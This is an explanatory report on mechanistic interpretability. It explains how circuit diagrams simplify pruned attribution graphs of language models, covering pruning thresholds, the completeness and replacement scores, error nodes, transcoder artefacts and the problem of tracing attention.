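# Simplified circuit diagrams in AI interpretability and what they leave out

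## What a circuit schematic shows and what lies behind it

A circuit schematic is a figure that uses a few labelled boxes, connected by arrows, to explain how a neural network produces a particular output. Such figures come from mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to work out what a trained model computes internally. A person draws the schematic, choosing what to include from a much larger graph that software has produced.

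*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes an example that recurs throughout this literature. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "Austin". In the paper's account, activity that stands for Dallas promotes activity that stands for Texas, while activity for the word "capital" promotes a tendency to name a capital. The Texas activity and that tendency together promote "Austin". A diagram of half a dozen boxes lets a reader grasp this in a few seconds as two steps, in which the model works out the state and then the state's capital.

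### Tokens, layers and features

Claude 3.5 Haiku is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. It reads text as tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation and special characters) and outputs one new token at a time. For every token position the model keeps a long list of numbers, the residual stream, and each layer reads from that list and adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the work of layer $\ell$ as two additions:

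$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

The first addition comes from an attention layer, which moves information between positions. At the last word of the prompt, "is", attention can copy information that earlier layers computed at "Dallas". An attention layer contains several heads, and each head determines both which positions to read from and what to copy from them. The second addition comes from an MLP layer (multi-layer perceptron), which passes the numbers at each position separately through many simple units called neurons. After the last layer, the model turns the numbers at the final position into a score, or logit, for every possible next token, and in this example "Austin" scores highest.

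Many neurons have no single meaning, so they don't work well as the boxes in a circuit diagram. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes one neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The usual explanation is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them. Researchers therefore look for features instead. A feature is a direction or unit inside a model that is active on a recognisable kind of input or promotes a recognisable output. Researchers usually find features by training a second network to decompose the model's activity. Lindsey and colleagues used a set of 30 million features.

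A person or another model labels a feature by reading examples of text that activate it. These labels are rough. For example, one of the "Texas" features in the Dallas example responds to law and government in Texas, which has little to do with its role in that prompt. Barez and colleagues' definition of a feature also requires more than a plausible label. The feature must be causally relevant to the concept it stands for, so that raising or suppressing it changes what the model does.

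A circuit is a set of model components or features, together with the connections between them, that produces a behaviour.

### How the circuit figure developed

Circuit schematics began with image recognition. Olah and colleagues studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, and drew circuits in which the nodes were features (often single neurons) and the edges were the network's own weights. Many circuits had fewer than a dozen features. In one, a car detector responds to wheels at the bottom of the area it covers and car windows at the top. In another, two mirrored pathways detect left-facing and right-facing dog heads, and a later unit responds to both. Each arrow represented a weight that anyone could look up and that was the same for every photograph. Olah and colleagues still left some connections out of the drawings. They mention a "long tail of smaller connections"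 outside their main account of the curve detectors, and they say in a side note that more direct pathways for dog heads skip the left and right branches.

Two years later, in *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) drew a circuit for how GPT-2 small, a language model, works out which of two named people receives something. Its nodes were 26 attention heads in seven classes. The researchers point out that this notion of a circuit is coarser than the one from 2020, because each component is a whole head, which may do several things. They did not investigate the MLP layers, although the model could not do the task when they knocked out every MLP layer after the first.

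The supernode diagrams that Lindsey and colleagues published in March 2025 went back to features. A supernode is a group of features that an author or a program treats as one unit and draws as one box. The diagrams gained detail, but their arrows now stood for effects measured on a single prompt. In the methods paper published with them, *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues say that the word "circuit" has loosened since 2020 and now often covers any subgraph with some measured strength on its edges. They say their own graphs fall short of the field's goal of interpretable units with connections that hold for every input.

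In diagrams that look much alike, a box with an arrow coming out of it may refer to a neuron and a fixed weight, to a class of attention heads on a whole set of similar sentences, or to a handful of features on one sentence. Barez and colleagues separate task-level circuits, which researchers derive from a dataset, from query-level circuits, which explain one input. A schematic of the 2025 kind shows a query-level circuit.

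The method spread quickly. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free code that May, with an interactive front end on Neuronpedia, an open platform for examining the insides of models. By August users had generated over 7,000 graphs there, according to a review by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, who came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations. There seems to be no count of papers for 2026, but new ones appeared throughout the year:

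- *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) repeats one of the 2025 case studies with ordinary neurons as nodes and gets analogous results, which suggests that the unit in the box is partly a choice of method.
- *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the graphs to a model that handles images as well as text. Human experts derive the final circuit.
- *CLT-Forge* (2026) is a software library for training the features and building the graphs at scale.
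- *ADAG* (2026) and *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) automate grouping and labelling, which authors otherwise do by hand.
- *DifFRACT* (2026) carries the approach over to image generators, where one graph explains one feature at one step of the process and not a whole picture.

In October 2026, Neuronpedia's front page still featured the graph tool, with a Dallas graph as its example, alongside newer tools. Attribution graphs are one of several established research methods in 2026.

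### The four layers

A circuit schematic simplifies a pruned attribution graph. The graph is derived from a replacement model, which approximates the original model.

A replacement model is a copy of the original model with some parts swapped for more readable features trained to imitate them. Ameisen and colleagues replace the MLP layers and keep the attention layers. Their features form a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. The transcoder is trained to reconstruct the MLP outputs accurately, with a penalty for having many features active at once.

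For an 18-layer research model, the imitation built with the largest transcoder produced the same top token as the original on only 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly hard because it used only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. A copy that differs this often is a poor basis for explaining any particular answer, so the researchers correct it separately for each prompt. They add back whatever the features failed to reconstruct, and they fix the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values from the original run. The resulting local replacement model reproduces the original's output exactly.

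That match comes from the corrections, so it isn't evidence that the copy reaches the answer the same way the model does. Ameisen and colleagues compare the copy to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function near one point but diverges from it elsewhere.

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model on one prompt and for one output token. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the possible outputs and the error nodes. Its edges are direct effects. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ has the value

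$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activity of the source and $w_{s \to t}$ is the push that one unit of that activity gives the target. If a "Dallas" feature had activity 4 and a weight of 0.5 onto a "Texas" feature, the edge would be worth 2. Because the attention patterns and normalisation factors are fixed, these effects simply add up: the sum of a feature's incoming edges is its input, before the threshold that decides whether it becomes active.

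The sums balance partly because of the error nodes, which stand for the part of the model's activity that the features fail to reproduce. An error node has arrows going out and none coming in, so a trace that reaches one stops there. This is tolerable in many graphs, but in one case it made it impossible to trace a refusal back to its origin. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request, in scrambled spelling, for malware. The model refused, and nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes.

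The graph has two further gaps that no node marks. Because the attention patterns are fixed, it shows what information moved between positions but not why the model attended to it. If a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt", the graph traces the answer "Sally" to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show that the model attended to that word because "Aunt" came just before it. In 2026 Neuronpedia added graphs with interpretable attention nodes, which partly fill this gap. The graph also shows only active features, though inactive ones sometimes matter. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, the name of a well-known person suppresses "can't answer" features. Explaining why the model answered requires knowing that these features were off, but the graph omits them by default.

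The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. A pruning program removes the nodes and edges that influence the output least, which typically leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, too many to fit on a page. A researcher then groups features into supernodes, picks the ones most important to the explanation and draws the arrows between them. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that their diagrams are "highly distilled and subjectively determined simplifications". They published the interactive graphs next to the figures for readers who want more detail.

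Researchers also select which cases to diagram. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the case studies they published are successes. A collection of clear schematics is therefore weak evidence that the model's mechanisms are generally clear.

An arrow in a schematic thus primarily describes the replacement model. To test whether it also describes the original model, researchers intervene by changing the original model's internal activity and observing the effect. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated California features in their place, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence for a Texas step, but it doesn't rule out other, parallel routes to "Austin".

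### Overstated tidiness

Every schematic omits things, and it would be useless if it didn't. But a figure is misleading when it makes a mechanism look more complete, more unified or more general than the evidence supports. This report calls all three problems "overstated tidiness".

A schematic misleads about completeness when it leaves out parts of the mechanism and readers take it for the whole. For example, Ameisen and colleagues asked a model which year World War II ended, with 1945 as option B. The resulting graph traces the answer "B" to a feature active on tokens that follow "(b)", but it doesn't show how the model knew that 1945 was right.

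A circuit diagram can mislead by showing one mechanism when several contribute. In the Dallas example, Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a post for the general public, presents the route through Texas as what the model does "rather than regurgitating a memorized response". The paper by Lindsey and colleagues, published the same day, also reports direct connections from Dallas to Austin. They call this direct route a shortcut that coexists with genuine two-step reasoning, and they describe parallel mechanisms as typical of the prompts they studied. The post warns that the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, but a reader could accept this and still think that the part shown was a single chain.

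Readers can mistake a figure made from one prompt for an account of a whole behaviour, for example by taking a schematic of how a model computes 36 + 59 as a description of how it adds in general. The multi-lab review calls attribution graphs "execution traces" because they can show how a model gets 57 + 39, but not directly how it gets $x + y$. The same caution applies to the best-known schematic after the Dallas one, in which Claude 3.5 Haiku settles on the rhyme word "rabbit" before it begins the second line of a couplet. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. They can't tell whether the model did no planning in the other half or whether their features missed it.

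## What automatic pruning removes from the graph

Before a researcher reads an attribution graph, a program removes most of its nodes and nearly all of its edges, using a rule that Ameisen and colleagues published with the method in March 2025. The rule ranks every node by its influence on the output, so anyone can calculate how much influence a cut removes. Changing the pruning settings can't restore what was left out earlier, when researchers built the replacement model and traced the graph.

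### How the program ranks nodes and edges

Written out in full, the weight of an edge from a source feature $s$ at layer $\ell_s$ to a target $t$ at layer $\ell_t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(W_{\mathrm{dec},s}^{\ell}\right)^{\top} J_{\ell \to t}\; W_{\mathrm{enc},t}$$

Here $W_{\mathrm{dec},s}^{\ell}$ is what the source writes into the MLP output of layer $\ell$, and $W_{\mathrm{enc},t}$ is the pattern the target reads. $J_{\ell \to t}$ is the linear map from that MLP output to the target's input, through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. Each edge therefore sums many routes through the model, including routes through different heads, and the graph records only the total.

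Direct effects alone make a poor ranking, because some features work mostly through others. Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", for example, the research model completes the acronym with "DAG". The features for "Analytics" contribute mainly by way of later features that promote "A", "DA" and then "DAG". To count such indirect effects, the program first turns the edges into shares. It takes the absolute value of every edge and divides by the total arriving at the same target:

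$$\hat{A}_{t,s} = \frac{|A_{s \to t}|}{\sum_u |A_{u \to t}|}$$

The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it, and the influence of one node on another is the sum over all paths between them. Squaring the matrix $\hat{A}$ gives the two-step paths, cubing it gives the three-step paths, and so on:

$$B = \hat{A} + \hat{A}^2 + \hat{A}^3 + \cdots = (I - \hat{A})^{-1} - I$$

Effects in the graph only run forward, so the powers eventually reach zero and the sum is finite.

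A toy graph has a prompt, two features, two error nodes and an output. The output gets 0.5 of its input from feature F1, 0.3 from feature F2 and 0.2 from an error node. F1 gets 0.6 of its input from the prompt and 0.4 from the other error node, while F2 gets all of its input from the prompt. The prompt has no direct edge to the output, but its influence is 0.6, with 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 coming through F1 and 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 through F2. F1 has an influence of 0.5, F2 of 0.3 and each error node of 0.2.

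The program ranks the nodes by their influence on the output and keeps the top ones that together account for about 80% of the total influence. If there are several candidate outputs, it weights each by its probability. It then recalculates each edge's share in the smaller graph and multiplies it by the influence of the edge's target to get a score. It keeps the highest-scoring edges that together account for about 98% of the total score. These settings typically reduce the number of nodes by a factor of about 10 and the number of edges by a factor of about 500.

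The 80% is a share of summed node influence, not the share of the behaviour that the graph explains. A long chain counts towards that sum once for every node on it. In the toy graph, the influences sum to 1.8. The prompt, F1 and F2 make up 1.4 of that, or 78%, and adding either error node would take the total past 80%, so the rule drops both. The pruned graph therefore has no error nodes, although 0.4 of the influence on the output started in them. In real graphs, pruning often keeps large error nodes, as it did for the scrambled malware request.

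Ameisen and colleagues call their thresholds arbitrary and say they chose them by hand to keep graphs readable. *DifFRACT* uses the same 80% and 98% thresholds for image generators, which leaves a median of 310 nodes in graphs that explain an image feature and 493 in graphs that explain a text feature. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, describe an open-source version that lets users set both thresholds, and their example uses 95% for edges. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) also limits the graph before pruning, tracing inputs only for the 7,500 most influential features to save memory. Two published graphs of the same prompt can therefore differ in size because of settings that figures rarely include.

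Taking absolute values also makes the ranking treat a feature that pushes "Austin" up exactly like one that pushes it down by the same amount. A feature that helps the output through one route and hurts it equally through another has no net effect, but it can rank near the top because the score adds the sizes of the two effects. The individual edges keep their signs, so a reader of the graph for "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" can still see that basketball features have negative edges to "football". But the 80% figure counts influence for and against the output together. Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative edges to zero instead, which would leave inhibition out of the ranking.

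### What the two scores count

Two scores measure how much of the computation a graph accounts for. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, write out both for a graph with a single output. Any influence on the output, traced back far enough, starts either at a prompt token or at an error node. The replacement score is the part that starts at prompt tokens:

$$\text{replacement} = \sum_{e\,\in\,\text{prompt}} B_{\text{out},\,e}$$

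The completeness score looks at one step at a time. For each feature $v$, and for the output, let $f_v$ be the share of its direct input that comes from features or prompt tokens. The score is the average of these shares, weighted by influence, with the output itself at weight one:

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\sum_v B_{\text{out},\,v}\, f_v}{\sum_v B_{\text{out},\,v}}$$

The toy graph has a replacement score of 0.60. Its completeness score is (1 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 1) / 1.8, or 0.78.

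Now suppose an author draws only the path from the prompt through F1 to the output. Ameisen and colleagues count pruned nodes as error when they score a pruned graph, so omitting F2 lowers the replacement score to 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 and completeness to 0.53. The drawing still looks whole because its arrows are all real and lead from the prompt to the output.

Completeness is the more lenient score because a well-explained step raises it even when the path behind that step breaks off. If every node in a chain draws 80% of its input from the node before and 20% from error, completeness is 0.80 at any chain length, but the replacement score falls to 0.8³, or about 0.51, after three steps. The gap can be large in practice. Ameisen and colleagues compared a cross-layer transcoder with per-layer transcoders, whose features write only to their own layer, on a sentence from a patent document that ends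 in "telephone". Completeness was nearly equal, at 0.80 for the cross-layer transcoder and 0.78 for the per-layer ones, but the replacement scores were 0.61 and 0.37.

A high replacement score doesn't mean that anyone understands the graph. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) builds graphs from the model's own neurons, and with all the neurons included the score is a perfect 1.0 because nothing has been simplified. Zhuo and colleagues found a milder version of this effect when they compared four transcoders. The one with the worst reconstruction had the second-best replacement score, which they attributed to it having more active features per token. The scores are therefore most useful for comparing graphs with similar numbers of active features.

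Replacement and completeness scores from 2026 vary with the model. *CLT-Forge* reports about 0.8 for replacement and 0.95 for completeness on two small models, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. On the larger Qwen3-8B, Zhuo and colleagues averaged 0.58 to 0.62 for replacement and 0.89 to 0.90 for completeness over 100 prompts. So even before pruning, roughly 40% of the influence on Qwen3-8B's output comes from error nodes.

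Ameisen and colleagues chose not to score their schematics, because these leave out "boring" but necessary features, such as those that mark a prompt as a maths problem. However, *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes Neuronpedia's versions of both scores, which rate a selection by giving credit only to the features in the chosen subgraph.

### The price of a smaller graph

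For one acronym prompt, Ameisen and colleagues published the same graph at four pruning thresholds:

| Share of node influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

The first cuts reduce completeness much less than later ones. Going from 236 nodes to 137 lowers it by 0.04, while going from 55 to 27 lowers it by 0.12, about ten times as much per node removed. At the default setting, 30% of the weighted input to the remaining nodes comes from error nodes or from features that the program removed. These figures are for one short prompt, but the researchers report that they can usually cut the number of nodes by a factor of ten with a loss of about 20% in completeness.

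Independent work gives some support to the idea that a tiny part of a model's computation settles its answer. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) studied ten models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using graphs of the model's own operations rather than trained features. For thousands of Wikipedia sentences, they kept the strongest operations, switched off the rest and ran what was left, which is a more direct test than an influence score. About 0.1% of the edges were enough to recover the most likely next token. With 1%, they recovered 40% to 60% of the probability that the full model spreads over possible tokens, and going much further took around ten times as many edges.

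A heavily pruned graph may explain fairly well why one token received the highest probability, but not why the other tokens received the probabilities they did. This matters for claims about a model's confidence or about outputs it nearly produced. For instance, explaining why a model almost refused a request may require many of the small contributions that a pruning program removes.

### What error nodes hide

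Pruning less restores features to the graph, but it doesn't explain what the error nodes contain. In the largest transcoders that Ameisen and colleagues trained, the normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5% for the 18-layer research model and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. These errors compound from layer to layer, which helps explain the 50% match between the research model and its uncorrected replacement. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, reports that removing error nodes on the residual stream severely disrupts the model, so the interpreted part of the circuit depends on a part that hasn't been interpreted.

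The error varies by layer. In Qwen3-8B, Zhuo and colleagues' best transcoder left 27% of the variation in MLP outputs unexplained on average, but about 40% in layers 15 to 19 of 36. Ameisen and colleagues found that middle layers hold many of the more abstract features, while early features tend to respond to particular words and late ones tend to promote particular outputs. If the same is true of Qwen3-8B, the graph is least complete in the layers where an intermediate idea, such as "Texas" in the Dallas example, would most likely be.

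Making transcoders larger reduces their error slowly. Zhuo and colleagues found that doubling the number of features cut the unexplained share by about 11% of its value. If that trend continued well beyond the sizes they trained, halving the unexplained share would take roughly 75 times as many features.

### Steps that cross-layer features skip

A graph can also omit a step without showing an error node in its place. A cross-layer feature can write to every later layer, so it can replace a series of similar features. Ameisen and colleagues show this with the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which calls for "Denmark". With per-layer transcoders, the graph contains a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. Cross-layer transcoders collapse these into features at layer 1, and the average path shrinks from 3.7 steps to 2.3.

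Much of this is helpful, since a reader would learn very little from seven boxes labelled "Copenhagen". But the per-layer graph also shows Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, and the two groups then reinforcing each other. The cross-layer graph doesn't show this interaction. Ameisen and colleagues say the cross-layer graph is unfaithful to the original model if the same interaction occurs there.

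Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, argue that the training method encourages transcoders to skip intermediate steps. They built a two-layer network by hand to compute (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR means that exactly one of the two inputs is true. The first layer handles the XORs, and a single neuron in the second layer combines the results. A cross-layer transcoder trained on this network reproduced its activity perfectly, but none of the transcoder's second-layer features was ever active. Eight first-layer features acted as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly, so the graph would show one step instead of the two the network is known to take.

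The incentive to skip steps comes from the training penalty on active features. In Ameisen and colleagues' method, this penalty depends on the length of a single vector that combines everything a feature writes across layers. That length grows only with the square root of the number of layers, so a feature that writes to nine layers incurs about three times the penalty of a feature that writes to one, while nine separate features incur about nine times the penalty. Skipping a step can even improve the replacement score, because a shorter path has fewer points where error can enter.

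Evidence from real language models supports the same conclusion, but is weaker. Lange and colleagues found that in Gemma 2 2B nearly all the contributions in cross-layer graphs came from the first two layers, whereas per-layer graphs drew on all layers about equally. For a passage of the MIT software licence that the model has memorised, the cross-layer graph suggests pure memorisation, while the per-layer graph includes features that also respond to lists of present-tense verbs in other texts. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell which graph is right, since nobody knows the true circuit and the extra structure might be an artefact of the per-layer transcoders. They propose a separate penalty for each layer that a feature writes to, but they hadn't tested this when they published. A reader who had tried it on Qwen 3 replied that it made little difference to how active features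 were spread over the layers.

The toy network proves that the failure can happen, but the Gemma results don't show how often it happens in practice. A short path in a cross-layer graph is therefore weak evidence that the model takes few steps. Building a second graph with per-layer transcoders is an easy check, though agreement between the two graphs wouldn't prove that the model takes few steps.

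### Features that stayed off

The graph doesn't show inhibition that turns a feature off, because it includes only active features. Once a well-known name has turned off the "can't answer" features, for example, the suppressing edges have no node to point to. A researcher who already suspects that a particular feature matters can add it to the graph by hand. Otherwise, the researcher has to search tens of millions of inactive features, nearly all of them irrelevant.

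Ameisen and colleagues got round this by comparing prompts. They paired prompts about known and unknown entities, such as Michael Jordan and the invented "Michael Batkin", and focused on features active in at least one prompt from each pair. This way, they could find a feature that is inactive for Jordan if it is active for Batkin. The method works well when a researcher can think of the right comparison. The team also suggests looking for features that would become active if a single other feature were removed, but only as an idea for future work.

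Averaging over many prompts doesn't solve the problem either. Researchers who study connections across prompts often discard pairs of features that are never active together, since most connections between such features do nothing. But if one feature reliably suppresses another, the two will never be active together, so this filter removes their connection even though it matters.

### Why attention moved the information

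The original graphs do not explain attention, and later work has done more to close this gap than any other. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, July 2025) returns to the two prompts where the gap had caused the most trouble, the one about Aunt Sally and the multiple-choice question about World War II.

Their method uses the way an attention head decides where to look. The head compares the position that is looking for information (the query, $q$) with each position that might supply it (the key, $k$), and gives each pair a score:

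$$\mathrm{score}(q,k) = x_q^{\top}\, W_{QK}\, x_k$$

where $x_q$ and $x_k$ are the residual streams at the two positions and $W_{QK}$ belongs to the head. If each residual stream is a sum of features plus a bias and an error, multiplying out the formula gives one term for every pair of features. The largest terms show which features at the two positions drew the head's attention. Kamath and colleagues also split each edge of the graph into the contributions of individual heads, so that a researcher knows which heads to examine.

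In the Aunt Sally example, the heads that carried "Sally" forward attended to it partly because it was a name and partly because it was the name of an aunt or uncle. Other heads had earlier marked it as such a name by attending from the first name to the title before it. In the multiple-choice question, the relevant heads generally attended to correct answers, and did so more strongly when the context called for choosing an option. Kamath and colleagues supported both accounts by changing the features involved. They then tried to trace how the model had recognised 1945 as correct, but error nodes kept them from following most of the path.

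An ordinary attribution graph loses information before any pruning begins, because each edge adds together the contributions of all the attention heads. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both cases, the features that decide the answer draw on much the same features at the word "banana", and nothing in those inputs explains the different answers. The answers differ because one set of heads carries the edge when the colour fits the fruit and another set carries it when it doesn't, which the summed edge doesn't show.

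The repair has drawbacks. To assign edges to heads, Kamath and colleagues replaced transcoders with features for the residual stream at every layer, so the steps through MLP layers are no longer linear. The resulting edges may be harder to interpret or may hold only for the prompt at hand. The method also breaks down each position's score separately, although positions compete for a head's attention. A researcher who needs to know why the head did not attend to other positions still has to find the important inhibitory effects by hand.

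*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a readable replacement for the attention layers, much as transcoders replace MLP layers. Neuronpedia now builds graphs with both kinds of replacement for Qwen3-1.7B, including a graph for the Dallas prompt. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) splits attention scores into readable parts and reports how much of each score remains unexplained, which gives attention something like an error node.

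*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) changes the model instead of the graph, using extra training to make GPT-2's attention sparse. On average, it then takes 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions to account for 90% of an edge. The resulting graph is easier to read, but it describes the retrained model rather than the original GPT-2.

These repairs aren't yet standard. *CLT-Forge*, released in 2026, still freezes attention patterns when it computes a graph and lists attention as future work. Unless a paper says it traced attention, it is safest to assume that its arrows show where information went but not why the model attended there.

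## How authors turn a pruned graph into boxes and arrows

Once the program has pruned the graph, a person usually turns it into boxes and arrows by hand in an interactive viewer. Lindsey and colleagues report that a trained reader can spot key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually forms an overall picture within one or two hours, not counting the experiments that test it.

Authors make some judgements before they start drawing. For their published case studies, the same researchers tagged nodes of interest so that an extra round of pruning would keep them. They also merged the error nodes at each token position into one, which hides the layers where the unexplained activity occurs. The graph that readers can explore online therefore already reflects the researchers' view of what matters.

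### Which features to group

Each feature node in the graph is one feature at one token position. In the acronym prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", three features are active on "Digital". They respond to the word in different contexts and capitalisations, but only its first letter matters here, and all three have positive edges to the same later nodes. Ameisen and colleagues therefore draw them as one box.

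Authors need groups like this because trained features are often narrower than the concept a reader cares about. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, but each candidate was active on only some. Larger transcoders had even narrower features. A feature is also often active at several neighbouring positions, which adds near-copies of it to the graph.

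No fixed rule determines what goes into a box. The researchers group features that are active in similar contexts, promote similar outputs or have similar edges, depending on the claim they want to make about the mechanism. They generally want the features in a group to promote each other and to push later nodes in the same direction. They also tried clustering features automatically, based on what the features write or how they connect, but no method produced all the groupings they needed.

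Ameisen and colleagues call the process "inherently somewhat subjective" and say that it likely loses information. It is also partly circular, because researchers group features with a claim about the mechanism in mind, then use the groups to illustrate that claim. Lindsey and colleagues reduce this problem by choosing labels and groups before measuring the results of interventions, so they can't regroup features to fit the outcome. But this doesn't show that another researcher would draw the same boxes. Ameisen and colleagues did not measure how coherent their groups are, leaving that judgment to readers.

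A single box can contain quite different features. In the graph for "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one box combines features for the name "Michael", a feature for the full name, features for other celebrities, and features that respond to both Jordan and unrelated concepts. One feature in this last group responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Jordan. The diagram shows that information about Jordan leads to "basketball", but grouping these features into one box hides how the model recognises him.

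Boxes drawn the same size can also hold different numbers of features and differ greatly in influence. In the acronym diagram, the box for putting a D first contains six features and the box for putting an A second contains one. Reversing the activity of that single feature barely changed the output, and the researchers had to push it five times as hard to get an effect.

### What to call the group

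To label a feature, a researcher can look at the text that activates it, the output tokens it promotes, and the features it connects to. The easiest features to label are those that respond to a particular word and those that promote a particular output, which get labels such as "say Austin". The more abstract features in the middle layers take more work.

Addition is an unusually good check on these labels because researchers can run every sum from 0 + 0 to 99 + 99 and plot exactly when a feature is active, instead of guessing from examples. When Ameisen and colleagues did this, they found they had made numerous mistakes when labelling features from text alone. For example, they had labelled one feature "sum ends in 5" because of what came next in the example texts, but it was a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. A feature for any sum ending in 5 would also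 respond to 47 + 28.

A mistake like this changes the mechanism in the drawing, because the first kind of feature looks up a pair of digits, while the second represents a result the model has already worked out. The team also struggled to tell apart features that estimate a sum at different levels of precision. In other cases, a feature seemed to respond to only a few inputs because those inputs were common in the dataset. The team doesn't give an error rate but expects labels to be worse in areas such as refusals, where nobody can try every possible input.

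Testing a feature on related prompts can catch some errors. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) examines a feature in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. The feature is active on "is" at the end of the Dallas prompt, so from that prompt alone it looks like a feature for the word "is". But on other prompts about cities and states, it was also active on "as" and "the", and by far most strongly on a "the" just before "capital". Birardi and Paulo therefore labelled it "say capital".

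A label can also be accurate about what a group of neurons responds to but much less accurate about how the group affects the model's output. *ADAG* compared an expert's labels with a language model's labels for eight hand-made groups of neurons in a Texas circuit, this time in Llama 3.1 8B. A second language model used each label to predict which words in the prompt would drive the group and which outputs the group would promote. The score was the correlation between these predictions and the measured effects. For the group called "state", the expert's label scored 0.93 on inputs but only 0.48 on outputs.

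Averaged over the eight groups, the expert and the language model scored about the same on inputs (0.78 and 0.77), but the language model scored higher on outputs (0.81 to the expert's 0.65). The comparison somewhat favours the language model, because the researchers kept the best of its 20 attempts at each label. Still, the result suggests that authors who label boxes by hand should check what each group promotes as carefully as what activates it.

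### Which groups to show

A schematic usually shows only the groups that help answer the author's question. According to Lindsey and colleagues, the "boring" features that authors leave out make up a large fraction of the active features and edges on a typical prompt. In an addition problem, these features include those that mark the prompt as maths and many that make the model more likely to output a number.

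The model needs these features to get the answer, but they don't explain why it outputs 95 rather than 94. Leaving them out is reasonable if the figure is meant to explain the choice between numbers, but a reader may wrongly conclude that the remaining boxes are enough to produce the answer.

Because of these omissions, Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the answer the remaining boxes account for. The omissions are a good reason not to treat a low score as a failure, but without any score, readers lack even a rough estimate of that share. The researchers hope future work will find a more principled way to separate the interesting parts of a graph and measure what is lost. One idea is to compare a family of similar prompts and set aside the features active on all of them.

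Birardi and Paulo estimate how much one hand-made Dallas drawing leaves out. The drawing is a public Neuronpedia graph of Gemma-2-2B, not Claude, in which a person selected 21 features and sorted them into five groups. That is about 2% of the 1,182 features in the researchers' own graph of the prompt. The selection has a completeness score of 0.70 and a replacement score of 0.30. The replacement score means that the selected features leave 70% of the influence on the output untraced. The published Claude diagram could score higher or lower.

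### Which arrows to draw

Once the groups exist, the many edges between their features have to become single arrows. For a source group $S$ and a target group $T$, Ameisen and colleagues calculate the strength of the arrow as

$$E_{S \to T} = \frac{\sum_{t \in T} x_t \sum_{s \in S} A'_{t,s}}{\sum_{t \in T} x_t}$$

$A'_{t,s}$ is most naturally read as the share of target feature $t$'s input that comes from source feature $s$, and $x_t$ (which the researchers write as "frac_external") as the share that comes from outside $t$'s own box. For each feature in the target box, the formula adds up the shares that come from the source box. It then averages these sums over the target features, giving less weight to features that get most of their input from others in the same box.

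Suppose a "Texas" box has two features. The first gets 60% of its input from "Dallas" features and the rest from elsewhere outside the box. The second gets 10% from "Dallas" features, 10% from elsewhere outside the box and 80% from the first Texas feature. A plain average would give the arrow a strength of 0.35. The formula gives (1 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1) / 1.2, or about 0.52, because the second feature gets most of its input from the first and so counts for less.

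The single number doesn't show how unevenly the two features depend on "Dallas". Grouping can also create a path that doesn't exist in the graph. If "Dallas" drives only one Texas feature, and only a different, unconnected Texas feature promotes "say Austin", the diagram still shows Dallas → Texas → say Austin. Grouping features that promote each other makes this less likely, but readers can't tell from the diagram whether this has happened.

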